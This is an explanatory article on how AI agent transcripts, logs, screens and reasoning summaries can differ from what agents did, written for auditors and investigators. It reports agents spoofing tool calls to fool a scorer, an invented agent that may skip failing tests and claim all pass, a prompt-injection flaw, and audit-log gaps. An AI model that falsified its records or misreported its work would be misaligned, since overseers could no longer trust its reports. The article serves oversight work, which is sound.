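# Divergence between what AI systems did and what users and auditors are shown

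## What an AI system leaves behind, and who sees it

An AI agent is a language model working through software that lets it run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. It may work for hours with nobody watching, so people mostly learn what it did afterwards, from records. The model writes some of these records, the surrounding software writes others, and a few come from a second model or a company's staff. The records can disagree with one another, and any of them can differ from what the agent did. Anyone who has to establish what happened, such as an engineer checking a repair or an investigator after a break-in, needs to know how each record was made and who contributed to it.

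### How a run works

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It cannot open a file on its own, so it runs inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that passes the model its inputs, carries out the actions it requests and records the run. In the loop that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, the model starts with a task, a set of tools and usually a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It writes some reasoning and then either answers or makes a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read or change a file, or use another service. The result, or an error message, becomes part of the input for the next step. A run may take a handful of steps or thousands. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard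 to reconstruct even what the agent saw, because its instructions come from several parties.

The transcript is the step-by-step record of one run, including the inputs, any reasoning that was kept, and the tool calls and their results. A run usually involves two organisations, the provider, which makes or serves the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use. A provider that sells its own agent is both.

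Raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the full text a model generates while working towards an answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that this is ordinary text, which the model writes before the final answer in the same stream of output. A parser (a program that splits the output at special markers) then sends the reasoning somewhere else, so whoever controls the parser controls who reads the reasoning.

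### Nine layers of record

The table runs from what lies closest to the event to what lies furthest from it.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Nobody; it is the arithmetic inside the model | Nobody afterwards, since it is usually gone | Almost nobody |
| Raw reasoning | The model | Whoever stores the readable text | The provider, or whoever runs an open-weight model |
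| Tool calls and results | The model writes the call, the tool or harness the result | The harness's operator, and sometimes the agent | The deployer's developers; users who open the details |
| System state | Every person or program with write access | The same people and programs | The owner of the files, database or service |
| Activity logs | The harness, the provider or a service the agent used | The administrator of each log | The log owner's engineers and security staff |
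| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model | The provider, then the deployer | Developers and users, if someone has switched it on |
| Screen display | The deployer's interface software | The deployer | The user |
| Agent's final report | The model | The deployer, before it reaches the screen | The user |
| Published incident report | Company staff or outside investigators | Its authors, and any company with a right to redact | The public |

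*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes a model's raw reasoning from its computation, which people often confuse. A reasoning trace is text the model produced, and reading it does not let anyone observe the computation. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text reports what determined the output, and experiments have found it imperfect.

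Most people never see a model's raw reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, states that no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, which a different model writes. By default, the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return only an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the developer's software to pass back in later turns. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text of its hosted models, but it reports how many reasoning tokens a request used and charges for them. Both companies give safety or the prevention of misuse as a reason for showing summaries. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks people who serve its open-weight models to return the raw reasoning unless a request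 excludes it.

System state is the actual condition of files, databases and services before and after a run, which the records describe. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A confirmation page can be misleading in the same way. Anthropic mentions WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, which checks on the server that an order went through instead of relying on the confirmation page. Later work overwrites system state, so without a copy from before the run there may be nothing to compare.

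An activity log is a record of events that the harness, the provider or an outside service writes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for all the inputs and outputs of every component, including reasoning. It also notes that such logs expire. When it was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for no storage.

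In the last layer, whoever owns the evidence controls how much of it others see. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. It kept the right to redact non-public information from what they published and limited them to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, while their private report to the company had over a hundred. METR states that, except where the text notes it, no redaction removed anything important to the conclusions, but the public cannot check this.

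A record made further from the agent can be more reliable than one made closer to it. A payment company's log of a transfer, for example, is further away than the agent's own transcript, but the agent probably could not edit it. Wang and colleagues sort the links between steps in a run by how they were created: software emitted them automatically, a person or model inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them. They rank the agent's own declarations weakest. They treat protection against tampering separately. In a tamper-evident record, later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. The descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed mention no such protection, so a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. Completeness, the share of relevant events that a record contains, is also a separate matter, because a log that can't be tampered with may still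 be missing half the events in a run.

The authoritative record is the account that prevails when accounts of the same event conflict. Archivists use the term slightly differently. MoReq, a European specification for records systems, explains that in ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, it means a record with authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. The Digital Preservation Coalition defines integrity as being complete and unaltered, and reliability as being a full and accurate representation of the facts. The difference matters for agents because an agent can write a false entry, which stays false even if nobody alters the file.

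### Four kinds of divergence

The simplest way for a record to differ from what happened is to omit something relevant. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical office agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits the agent's first attempt at a different email, the policy check that blocked it, the rewritten version and the human approval that followed. Every line in the log is true, but an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

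Software faults also cause omissions. In 2025, developers complained in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* that the reasoning model o3 kept returning empty summaries when they had requested detailed ones. One posted a response that used 512 reasoning tokens but had an empty summary field. OpenAI said the likely cause was a problem in the model's behaviour, more common in long conversations and around tool calls, and rolled back the change responsible. Some users reported that the problem persisted.

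Condensation replaces a longer version with a shorter one. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, which is probably what most users want. But which ideas are key depends on the reader. A single remark about leaving out a test could matter more to an investigator than several pages of debugging.

In substitution, the reader sees a different text, possibly written by another model, in place of the original. A developer in the same forum thread worked around the empty summaries by having another model write what he called "fake" reasoning for the interface. Users of that product read fluent reasoning that the model doing the work had never produced. Nothing suggests malice; the developer had a blank space on the screen to fill. An ordinary reasoning summary written by a second model is a mild case of substitution as well as condensation, since none of its sentences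 need appear in the original.

Falsification means making a record show something other than what happened, so that a reader will believe it. The agents in the Hugging Face affair did this with spoofed tool calls, which are transcript entries that show a different command or result from the real one. METR found successful, small-scale spoofing in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

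Of the four, only falsification requires an intent to mislead. Systems routinely omit, condense or substitute parts of a record for speed, privacy or screen space. Anthropic, for example, says the main benefit of leaving out the reasoning text is that the visible answer starts sooner. Even a false statement by an agent may be a mistake, and distinguishing a mistake from falsification usually requires a record from a lower layer.

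### An invented run

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test suite, a set of small programs that check whether software behaves as it should. The agent makes 40 tool calls and writes 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The user sees a 2,400-token summary and nine lines of activity, such as "Edited files" and "Ran tests". The agent then reports that all 212 tests pass. But the test runner, the program that executes the suite, recorded 198 passed and 14 skipped.

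A user who reads only the final report concludes that the software works. The nine lines of activity give no reason to doubt this, because the agent did run the tests. With nine lines for 40 calls, some calls must share a line or have none, but the user can't tell which from the screen. The summary might mention the skipped tests, but if it doesn't, that proves little, because it is a fifth as long as the reasoning and another model chose what went into it. An attentive user could at least work out how much text is missing from the bill, which covers all 12,000 tokens.

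A colleague with the transcript finds the test runner's output and sees that 14 tests, or one in fifteen, were skipped, although the agent reported that everything passed. This doesn't yet show that the agent cheated. Those tests may need a database that the agent's machine lacks, and the team may have marked them for skipping months ago. In that case, the agent carelessly wrote "everything passed" when it should have written "nothing failed". Or the agent may have added the skip markers itself, to tests it could not repair. The tool calls that edited files should show which happened, and comparing the test files from before and after the run would confirm it without relying on the transcript.

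Someone at the provider with access to the raw reasoning might also find a stated motive, such as a remark that the user only wanted the errors gone. That is useful evidence, but it is still the model's account of itself. An outsider who reads in a published report that "an agent overstated its test results" cannot tell whether the agent was careless or disabled the tests.

### What three users of records need

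Accountability means establishing whether the system complied with the rules and who is responsible if it did not, which takes more than a list of actions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale (2026) calls for a trail from which an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. Suppose that in the invented run a company rule requires a person's approval before anyone disables a test. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check compliance with that rule, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that one missing field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check. Responsibility may also run through a chain from the user to the agent, to a second agent, to a tool, and a log that names only the last link will point to the wrong party.

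Incident investigators need the lower layers to work out why something happened. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but do not contain enough to establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised the instructions as suspect and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences. Generally, only developers and deployers hold such material. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary submissions and contain no activity logs.

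An external auditor needs to know whether a company's claims hold in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. For an auditor, the 14 skipped tests would mainly be one case among many. To check a claim that an agent reports test results accurately, the auditor needs many runs, with the test runner's output beside each report. The auditor also needs to know who picked the runs, because a company that selects its own sample can mislead with genuine records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take from the company on trust. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could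 rule out material deception by the company.

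## What screens and activity logs leave out

An auditor can measure how much a product's screen and logs leave out by having the agent carry out a list of known actions, such as opening a file with an unusual name or sending a message that contains a random code word. The auditor then looks for each action on the screen, in the log that the customer can export, and in the file server, mailbox or database on which the agent acted. The last check is needed because the log may be right not to list an email as sent if the email never reached the mail server.

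The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a match. The line "Read 3 files" doesn't name the files, so it should not count as showing them. Reads also need extra care because opening a file doesn't change it, and many servers record reads only if an administrator has turned on read logging.

### A test with 50 planted actions

Suppose an agent carries out 50 planted actions. The tester finds all 50 in the receiving systems, 46 in the log and 12 on the screen, and every action on the screen is also in the log.

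| Where the tester finds the action | Actions | Who can learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving system, log and screen | 12 | The user, at a glance |
| Receiving system and log | 34 | Anyone with access to the log |
| Receiving system only | 4 | Someone who checks the receiving system itself |

A user who can open the log can recover the 34 actions that were missing only from the screen. The four that never reached the log are more serious, and the tester should look for what they have in common. If all four involved files that the user had asked the agent not to mention, anyone who knows that this request keeps actions out of the log can use it to read files unnoticed. If they share nothing except that the system was busy, the log probably drops entries under load.

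The log recorded 92% of the 50 actions in this test, but that is a small sample. Even if these actions resemble ordinary use, the true share of missing entries could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. A perfect score would not prove the log complete either, because a log that misses one action in twenty on average would still record all 50 about 8% of the time.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit log

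On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's documents and email. He was deliberately triggering log entries to test a feature that his company was building. According to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened it, and he could make this happen at will by asking Copilot not to link to the file.

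According to Microsoft's documentation, a Copilot log entry should list every file, email or other resource that the assistant used for its answer, along with any sensitivity label. By design, the log records this as Copilot activity and not as ordinary file access by the user. If an employee reached a confidential document through Copilot and the Copilot entry omitted it, there would therefore be no ordinary access entry for it either.

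Microsoft marked Korman's report as "reproducing" on 7 July, but by 10 July the behaviour had changed. On 2 August the company told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but gave it no CVE number, the public identifier for security flaws, because customers had nothing to install. In a call on 14 August, it told him it did not plan to disclose the problem. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. Korman does not report any technical explanation from Microsoft for the missing entries.

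The fix appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record named the files. They were also listed in a second set of records, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox for compliance. The test used a single request with a single wording, so it shows that Microsoft closed the known gap but is little evidence about other gaps. The fix also does not restore old entries, so an organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have holes in its log and cannot locate them from the log alone.

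Companies also have a legal reason to want fewer records. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file while searching, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file.

### Short displays in Claude Code

In early 2026 Anthropic shortened the progress display of Claude Code, its coding agent. Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism* reports that version 2.1.20 replaced the names of the files the agent read with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and a keyboard shortcut to expand it. Developers objected, and according to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, their reasons for wanting the names included security checks, reviewing the conversation later, and stopping an agent that had opened the wrong files before it wasted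 more tokens.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, argued that the change made the display easier to follow. According to a summary by the software company Tessl, he said that too much detail overloads people and that the file names remained available in verbose mode, an optional, fuller display. When users complained that this mode showed too much, Anthropic changed it. Cherny wrote on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that verbose mode now showed full file paths again, with further detail behind the shortcut.

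In February Anthropic had also begun hiding the model's reasoning in Claude Code unless users opted to see it. In another Hacker News thread, bcherny said this changed only the interface, not the reasoning, and saved the time needed to produce summaries. But the transcripts saved on users' computers then lacked the reasoning too. One user had analysed such transcripts and concluded that the model was thinking much less than before. He replied that the missing text had probably influenced the analysis, though he confirmed that Anthropic had also lowered the default effort setting. The user rejected this explanation and accused the company of hiding a real reduction. Without the missing text, nobody could settle the dispute from the local files.

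There is a reasonable case for short displays, since few people read forty lines of file names and the lines can bury the one error message that matters. Short displays also save time and keep file names that could identify a client off a shared screen. But a person supervising an agent can only stop the mistakes they can see. Verbose mode is also a poor remedy for a blind developer, whose screen reader cannot skim and has to read out everything. How much a short display matters depends largely on whether the product still stores what it hides. An attentive user can reveal file names with a keyboard shortcut, which is a minor inconvenience, but cannot expand reasoning that was never saved to the local transcript.

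### Answers that disappear

Some chatbot services display an answer and then remove it. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot would begin typing out information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and suggest another topic.

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured how often this happened on five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Their paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), compares what appeared on the screen with the data that reached the user's machine. They asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. A program typed the questions as a user would and saved the answers shown on the screen, while the researchers decrypted the network traffic behind them.

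When asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing only an error message and a content warning. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that arrived before a block was on average almost as long as a full answer. Baidu-Chat sent whole answers but hid most of the text.

Ablove and colleagues attribute the blocking to filters outside the model, which providers add to meet China's legal rules on content. These filters must not delay the reply too much, which helps explain why text can reach the screen before a filter removes it. The researchers' program failed to capture text that appeared only briefly, so a tester needs a continuous screen recording or a copy of the network traffic. The tester also needs to run each query several times, since only 29 of the 349 queries whose answers the services blocked at this late stage were blocked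 in all five runs.

Users outside China describe something similar. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, from spring 2026, users of Google's site for trying out its models complained that whole answers vanished behind a "Content blocked" notice. They wrote that previously the text had stopped where the filter triggered, and everything before that had stayed. A reply that appears to come from Google staff said that this seemed to be working as intended and asked for a screen recording. One user pointed out that nobody can record an unpredictable event without recording every session. Besides losing fiction, users may act on an answer before it disappears and then have no copy to show what it said.

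### Requests answered by another model

A screen can also misstate or omit which model did the work. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved individual ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the models used for this handled such topics with extra care and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). But users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask. Subscribers complained of "silent overrides" that they could neither switch off nor easily notice (TechRadar, *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*).

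OpenAI's coding service had a similar problem in February 2026. A subscriber who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different, switched on detailed logging, and found GPT-5.2 named in a response of 12 February. The Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026) includes the log extract. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives the likely reason, which is that automated monitors rerouted requests that looked like risky hacking work to the less capable model. The request logs already named the model that had answered, but only a test version of the command-line program told users about the switch. OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days.

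Sometimes the records conflict. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, LyraHalewick reported selecting GPT-5.5 Thinking but receiving answers labelled GPT-5.4 from late April 2026. The exported data had separate fields for the model selected and the model used, and these differed on every message. Another user saw the same message labelled 5.5 on a phone and 5.4 in a web browser. When asked, the model always named the version the user had selected. The labels returned to normal after about two weeks, without a public explanation. The fault may have been only in the labels. All of these records came from OpenAI, so the users had nothing independent to check them against.

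Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, so that it would answer some requests about advanced AI development less effectively without telling the user. The company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The selected model still wrote the answers, so its name in a log would have been accurate but would not have revealed the restriction. To detect the weakening, a tester would have had to compare the quality of many answers.

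Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take time to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and released sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and began passing flagged requests openly to another model, Opus 4.8. Its apps now show a notice when this happens and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

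Developers who connect their own software to Claude models have to read the right fields to know which model responded. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a marker that appears in the response where one model takes over from another. For about an hour afterwards, later messages in the conversation may go straight to the replacement, and those responses carry no marker because no model declined them. If a switch happens partway through a response that arrives in pieces, the response's opening message will already have named the original model. A log that keeps only that message will list the wrong model, so developers also need to save the final record of each attempt. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool, records which model produced each response.

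### Text that the model no longer has

Even a complete transcript can mislead, because the model may not have had all of it when it acted. A model's context is the text it takes in before producing its next output. The harness normally resends the earlier conversation each time, but it can leave parts out.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change to Claude Code that went wrong. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits and commands. To save time and money, Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of recent input in a temporary cache. The cache discards this copy after a period of inactivity, and the next request has to process everything again. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to make a small saving by reducing the text to process.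 If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to keeping it all.

After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug cleared all but the most recent block of the model's reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The model kept issuing commands with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier ones. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

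The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101. Idle sessions are common. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A planted-action test that uses only fresh sessions would have missed the bug.

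If a transcript from those two weeks shows the agent giving a reason to leave a file alone and later editing that file, the harness may have stopped sending the agent its earlier reasoning before the edit. An investigator reading the transcript could mistakenly conclude that the agent ignored that reasoning.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and a long run may exceed that limit. Context compaction deliberately drops material to stay within it. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how the model writes a summary when the conversation approaches a chosen length, after which later requests drop the messages before the summary. OpenAI's *Compaction* gives an example with a threshold of 200,000 tokens. Developers can also clear old tool results without summarising them, which Anthropic's *Context editing* suggests for work with heavy tool use.

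Suppose a user tells an agent early in a long run not to touch the billing folder, and the harness later compacts the conversation, replacing the earlier messages with a summary that omits this instruction. When the agent edits the folder, the instruction will still be on the user's screen but no longer in the model's context. To find the cause, an investigator needs the summary and the point at which it replaced the earlier messages. In Inspect, compaction changes only what the model receives, and the full history remains, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Other harnesses may keep only the shortened version, so a test should plant an instruction early, force a compaction and then check both what the log retains and what the model received.

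### How long the records last

Logs also expire, after periods that differ by product and contract. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Microsoft keeps audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. Its standard audit service includes logs of its own Copilot products. Transcripts on a user's own machine can expire too. In the thread where bcherny explained the hidden reasoning, one user said Claude Code's default was 20 days, while another assumed it was 30. The first user, who had relied on old logs to investigate the tool's decline, recommended raising it to 365.

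For customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement, Anthropic does not store data from eligible features after it returns the response, unless a law or court order requires it. This protects confidential material, but it also leaves investigators without a copy to check the deployer's account against, and any prompt or output the deployer did not save is lost. The system the agent acted on may still hold traces of the agent's actions, but it is unlikely to show which instructions the model had at the time.

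## How displayed reasoning summaries differ from the full reasoning

Someone who wants to know why an agent took a step can usually see, at best, a summary of its reasoning. The summary may be much shorter than the full reasoning, leave out the remark that mattered, or present a guess as a fact. Few people outside the provider can compare it with the full reasoning.

### From o1 to the newest models

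OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning with its model o1 in September 2024. Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that ChatGPT displayed details of the reasoning but not the raw text. For a while other companies showed more. According to commenters in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic used no summariser for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users could once read the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

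Anthropic began summarising its models' reasoning with Claude 4 in 2025. According to the system card, as quoted by one commenter, a smaller model summarised the longer thought processes, about 5% of the total, and users saw the rest in full. Commenters recalled a similar statement in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but found none in those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One suspected that Anthropic now summarised more of the reasoning, or all of it, while another thought the text read too naturally for that. Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide for developers described what Claude 4 models returned simply as a summary.

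The style of displayed reasoning does not reliably indicate whether it is a summary. Anthropic says that on Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so someone who checked only the opening could mistake a summary for the full reasoning. The reasoning in saved Claude conversations from 2025 may be incomplete.

According to the current documentation, no setting on Anthropic's models now returns the raw reasoning. OpenAI gives developers a summary only if they request one, and some developers must first verify their organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes each step of reasoning as having an encrypted signature and an optional summary. The summary may be empty because of a setting, because the model reasoned very little, or because the reasoning involved images.

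| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Summary on request | Summary, on request for the newest models | Optional summary |
| Encrypted copy for the developer | By default when OpenAI does not store the response | With every block of reasoning | With every reasoning step |
| Check against the earlier conversation | From GPT-6.2 | All accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; newer accounts on four other models | Stricter validation since Gemini 3 |

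### How a summary reaches the user

When a developer requests summaries from one of Anthropic's newest models, a second model condenses the reasoning. Anthropic's server streams the summary to the developer's software, followed by an encrypted copy of the reasoning and then the answer. The software determines how much of the summary to display and whether to save it.

When the software returns the model's encrypted reasoning on the next turn, the server decrypts it and gives the model the full text, if the settings allow it. The model never receives the summary, so the user and the model work from different versions of the conversation. If the summary omitted a doubt about a test result, the model can still act on that doubt later, and the user will see the model change course for no apparent reason.

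The summary can stream while the model is still reasoning, so the summariser may have to condense the early reasoning before the model has finished. It may then leave out a passing remark that would later explain a deleted file.

Summaries are also easy to mistake for the model's own words, because they often use the first person. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the summary has more than 70 and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm.

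Anthropic's newest models can write progress updates, short notes between tool calls for the person watching. The developer receives a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two. If the developer has also requested reasoning summaries, the response doesn't show which summaries are of notes and which are of reasoning. An investigator could therefore mistake a note meant for the user for the model's private reasoning. The models also write fewer updates during long chains of tool calls, when a supervisor might want them most.

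An empty summary is hard to interpret. In spring 2026, a developer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that requests for concise summaries returned nothing. Someone who replied reproduced the fault on three models, although the other settings still worked. Anthropic may also withhold part of the reasoning for safety and send the developer only encrypted data. Developers can't rely on asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer instead, because Anthropic's newest models may refuse.

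### Encrypted blocks as evidence

In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs on his own computer to inspect Claude's reasoning. He found a 600-character signature and no text. The signature held an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which he could not read because Anthropic holds the key.

Such a block still has some value as evidence, because Anthropic's server accepts it only if Anthropic's system produced the reasoning inside. But acceptance alone doesn't show that the reasoning belongs to the conversation in which the block appears. For example, a deployer could take a log containing a genuine block and insert a user request to delete some backups before it. Without a further check, the server would still accept the block.

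Anthropic has begun to close this gap. According to its help article *Preserved thinking*, the server now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block match those that produced it. If they differ, the server returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. To tell whether the check applied, an investigator therefore needs to know the model and, for these last four, when the account was created.

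OpenAI's check, which began with GPT-6.2, is looser. If someone rewrites an earlier tool result, the server removes the reasoning that follows it and reports a mismatch. Deleting a whole message does not by itself cause a mismatch, so a block could pass even though the log is missing an instruction the model received. Anthropic's check still lets developers leave out some blocks from earlier turns, so a pass doesn't prove that all the reasoning is there.

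Neither check tests whether the earlier messages were true. If a tool returned a false result and the model reasoned from it, the block would still match that result.

Only the provider's server can run these checks. The developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that blocks from four of Anthropic's models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. An outside investigator would therefore need the deployer's cooperation even to test a block, and a successful test would not reveal the text. A readable summary saved beside the block may not be protected. For example, if a developer adds text to a block that arrived without any, Anthropic's server ignores the added text and uses the encrypted copy. To turn a block into readable evidence, the provider would have to decrypt it and confirm which model produced it, when, and for which account.

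Anthropic tells developers who remove a password or personal data from a saved conversation to remove every later block too, because the reasoning may repeat what they removed. A deployer that follows this advice after a leak may erase the encrypted reasoning from the part of the run that investigators want to examine.

### A comparison of 33 pairs

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues compared displayed summaries with the hidden reasoning. On programming contest problems from Codeforces, the reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. Raw reasoning often repeats itself, so the summaries did not necessarily omit four fifths of the content.

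To study the content, the researchers used problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They examined 18 pairs from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping only those in which the hidden text was within 5% of the length the provider reported. AI tools flagged possible mismatches, and the researchers then read every pair.

In one case, Opus guessed a region's area from memory in its full reasoning and put a question mark after the figure. The summary stated the guess as fact, then gave the correct, calculated area two sentences later. A reader could not tell that the first figure was a guess Opus had discarded.

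In nine of the 18 Opus pairs, the model stated the answer before working it out. Eight of the summaries also gave the answer in advance. The ninth opened with the answer too, but it replaced the model's "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates". The calculation that followed was the same, but the new wording made a check on an answer the model already had look like the way it found the answer.

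The worst mismatch came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In its full reasoning, the model counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395, simplified the fraction to 128/693, and then made a few remarks on how to present the answer. The summary covered only those remarks and contained no mathematics.

Panfilov and colleagues think these errors are to be expected when a weaker model summarises a stronger one. They do not give a total count of mismatches, so their examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Two texts of the same length can also differ in wording, which matters when a finding depends on one phrase. All 33 pairs concern mathematics, and a summariser might do better or worse with an agent's reasoning about whether to obey an instruction.

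### Studies that score summaries

Researchers measuring a model's honesty sometimes have only summaries. Suppose they plant a hint in each question and count how often the model admits to using it. Let p be the share of runs in which the raw reasoning contains an admission, and k the share of those admissions that the summary keeps. If the summariser never invents an admission, the researchers will measure an admission rate of p × k.

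Say model A admits using the hint in 60% of runs and its summariser keeps 70% of the admissions. The measured rate is 42%. Model B admits it in only 50% of runs, but its summariser keeps 90%, which gives 45%. The study would rank B as more honest, when the raw text shows the opposite. Nor could it separate a change in the model from a change in the summariser between two versions. (Even p measures only what the model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer.)

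Summary length can also mislead readers about the full reasoning. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) tracks 11 features, such as attention to checking sources, in summaries produced at low and high reasoning effort. Among summaries of 51 to 100 tokens, the median number of features was six at low effort and two at high effort. But among high-effort summaries, the median generally rose with length, reaching eight in the longest group. The short high-effort summaries probably showed fewer features because a short summary of long reasoning has to leave more out, though nobody can confirm this without the raw text. Someone who counted features only in short summaries might instead conclude that the model was less thorough at high effort.

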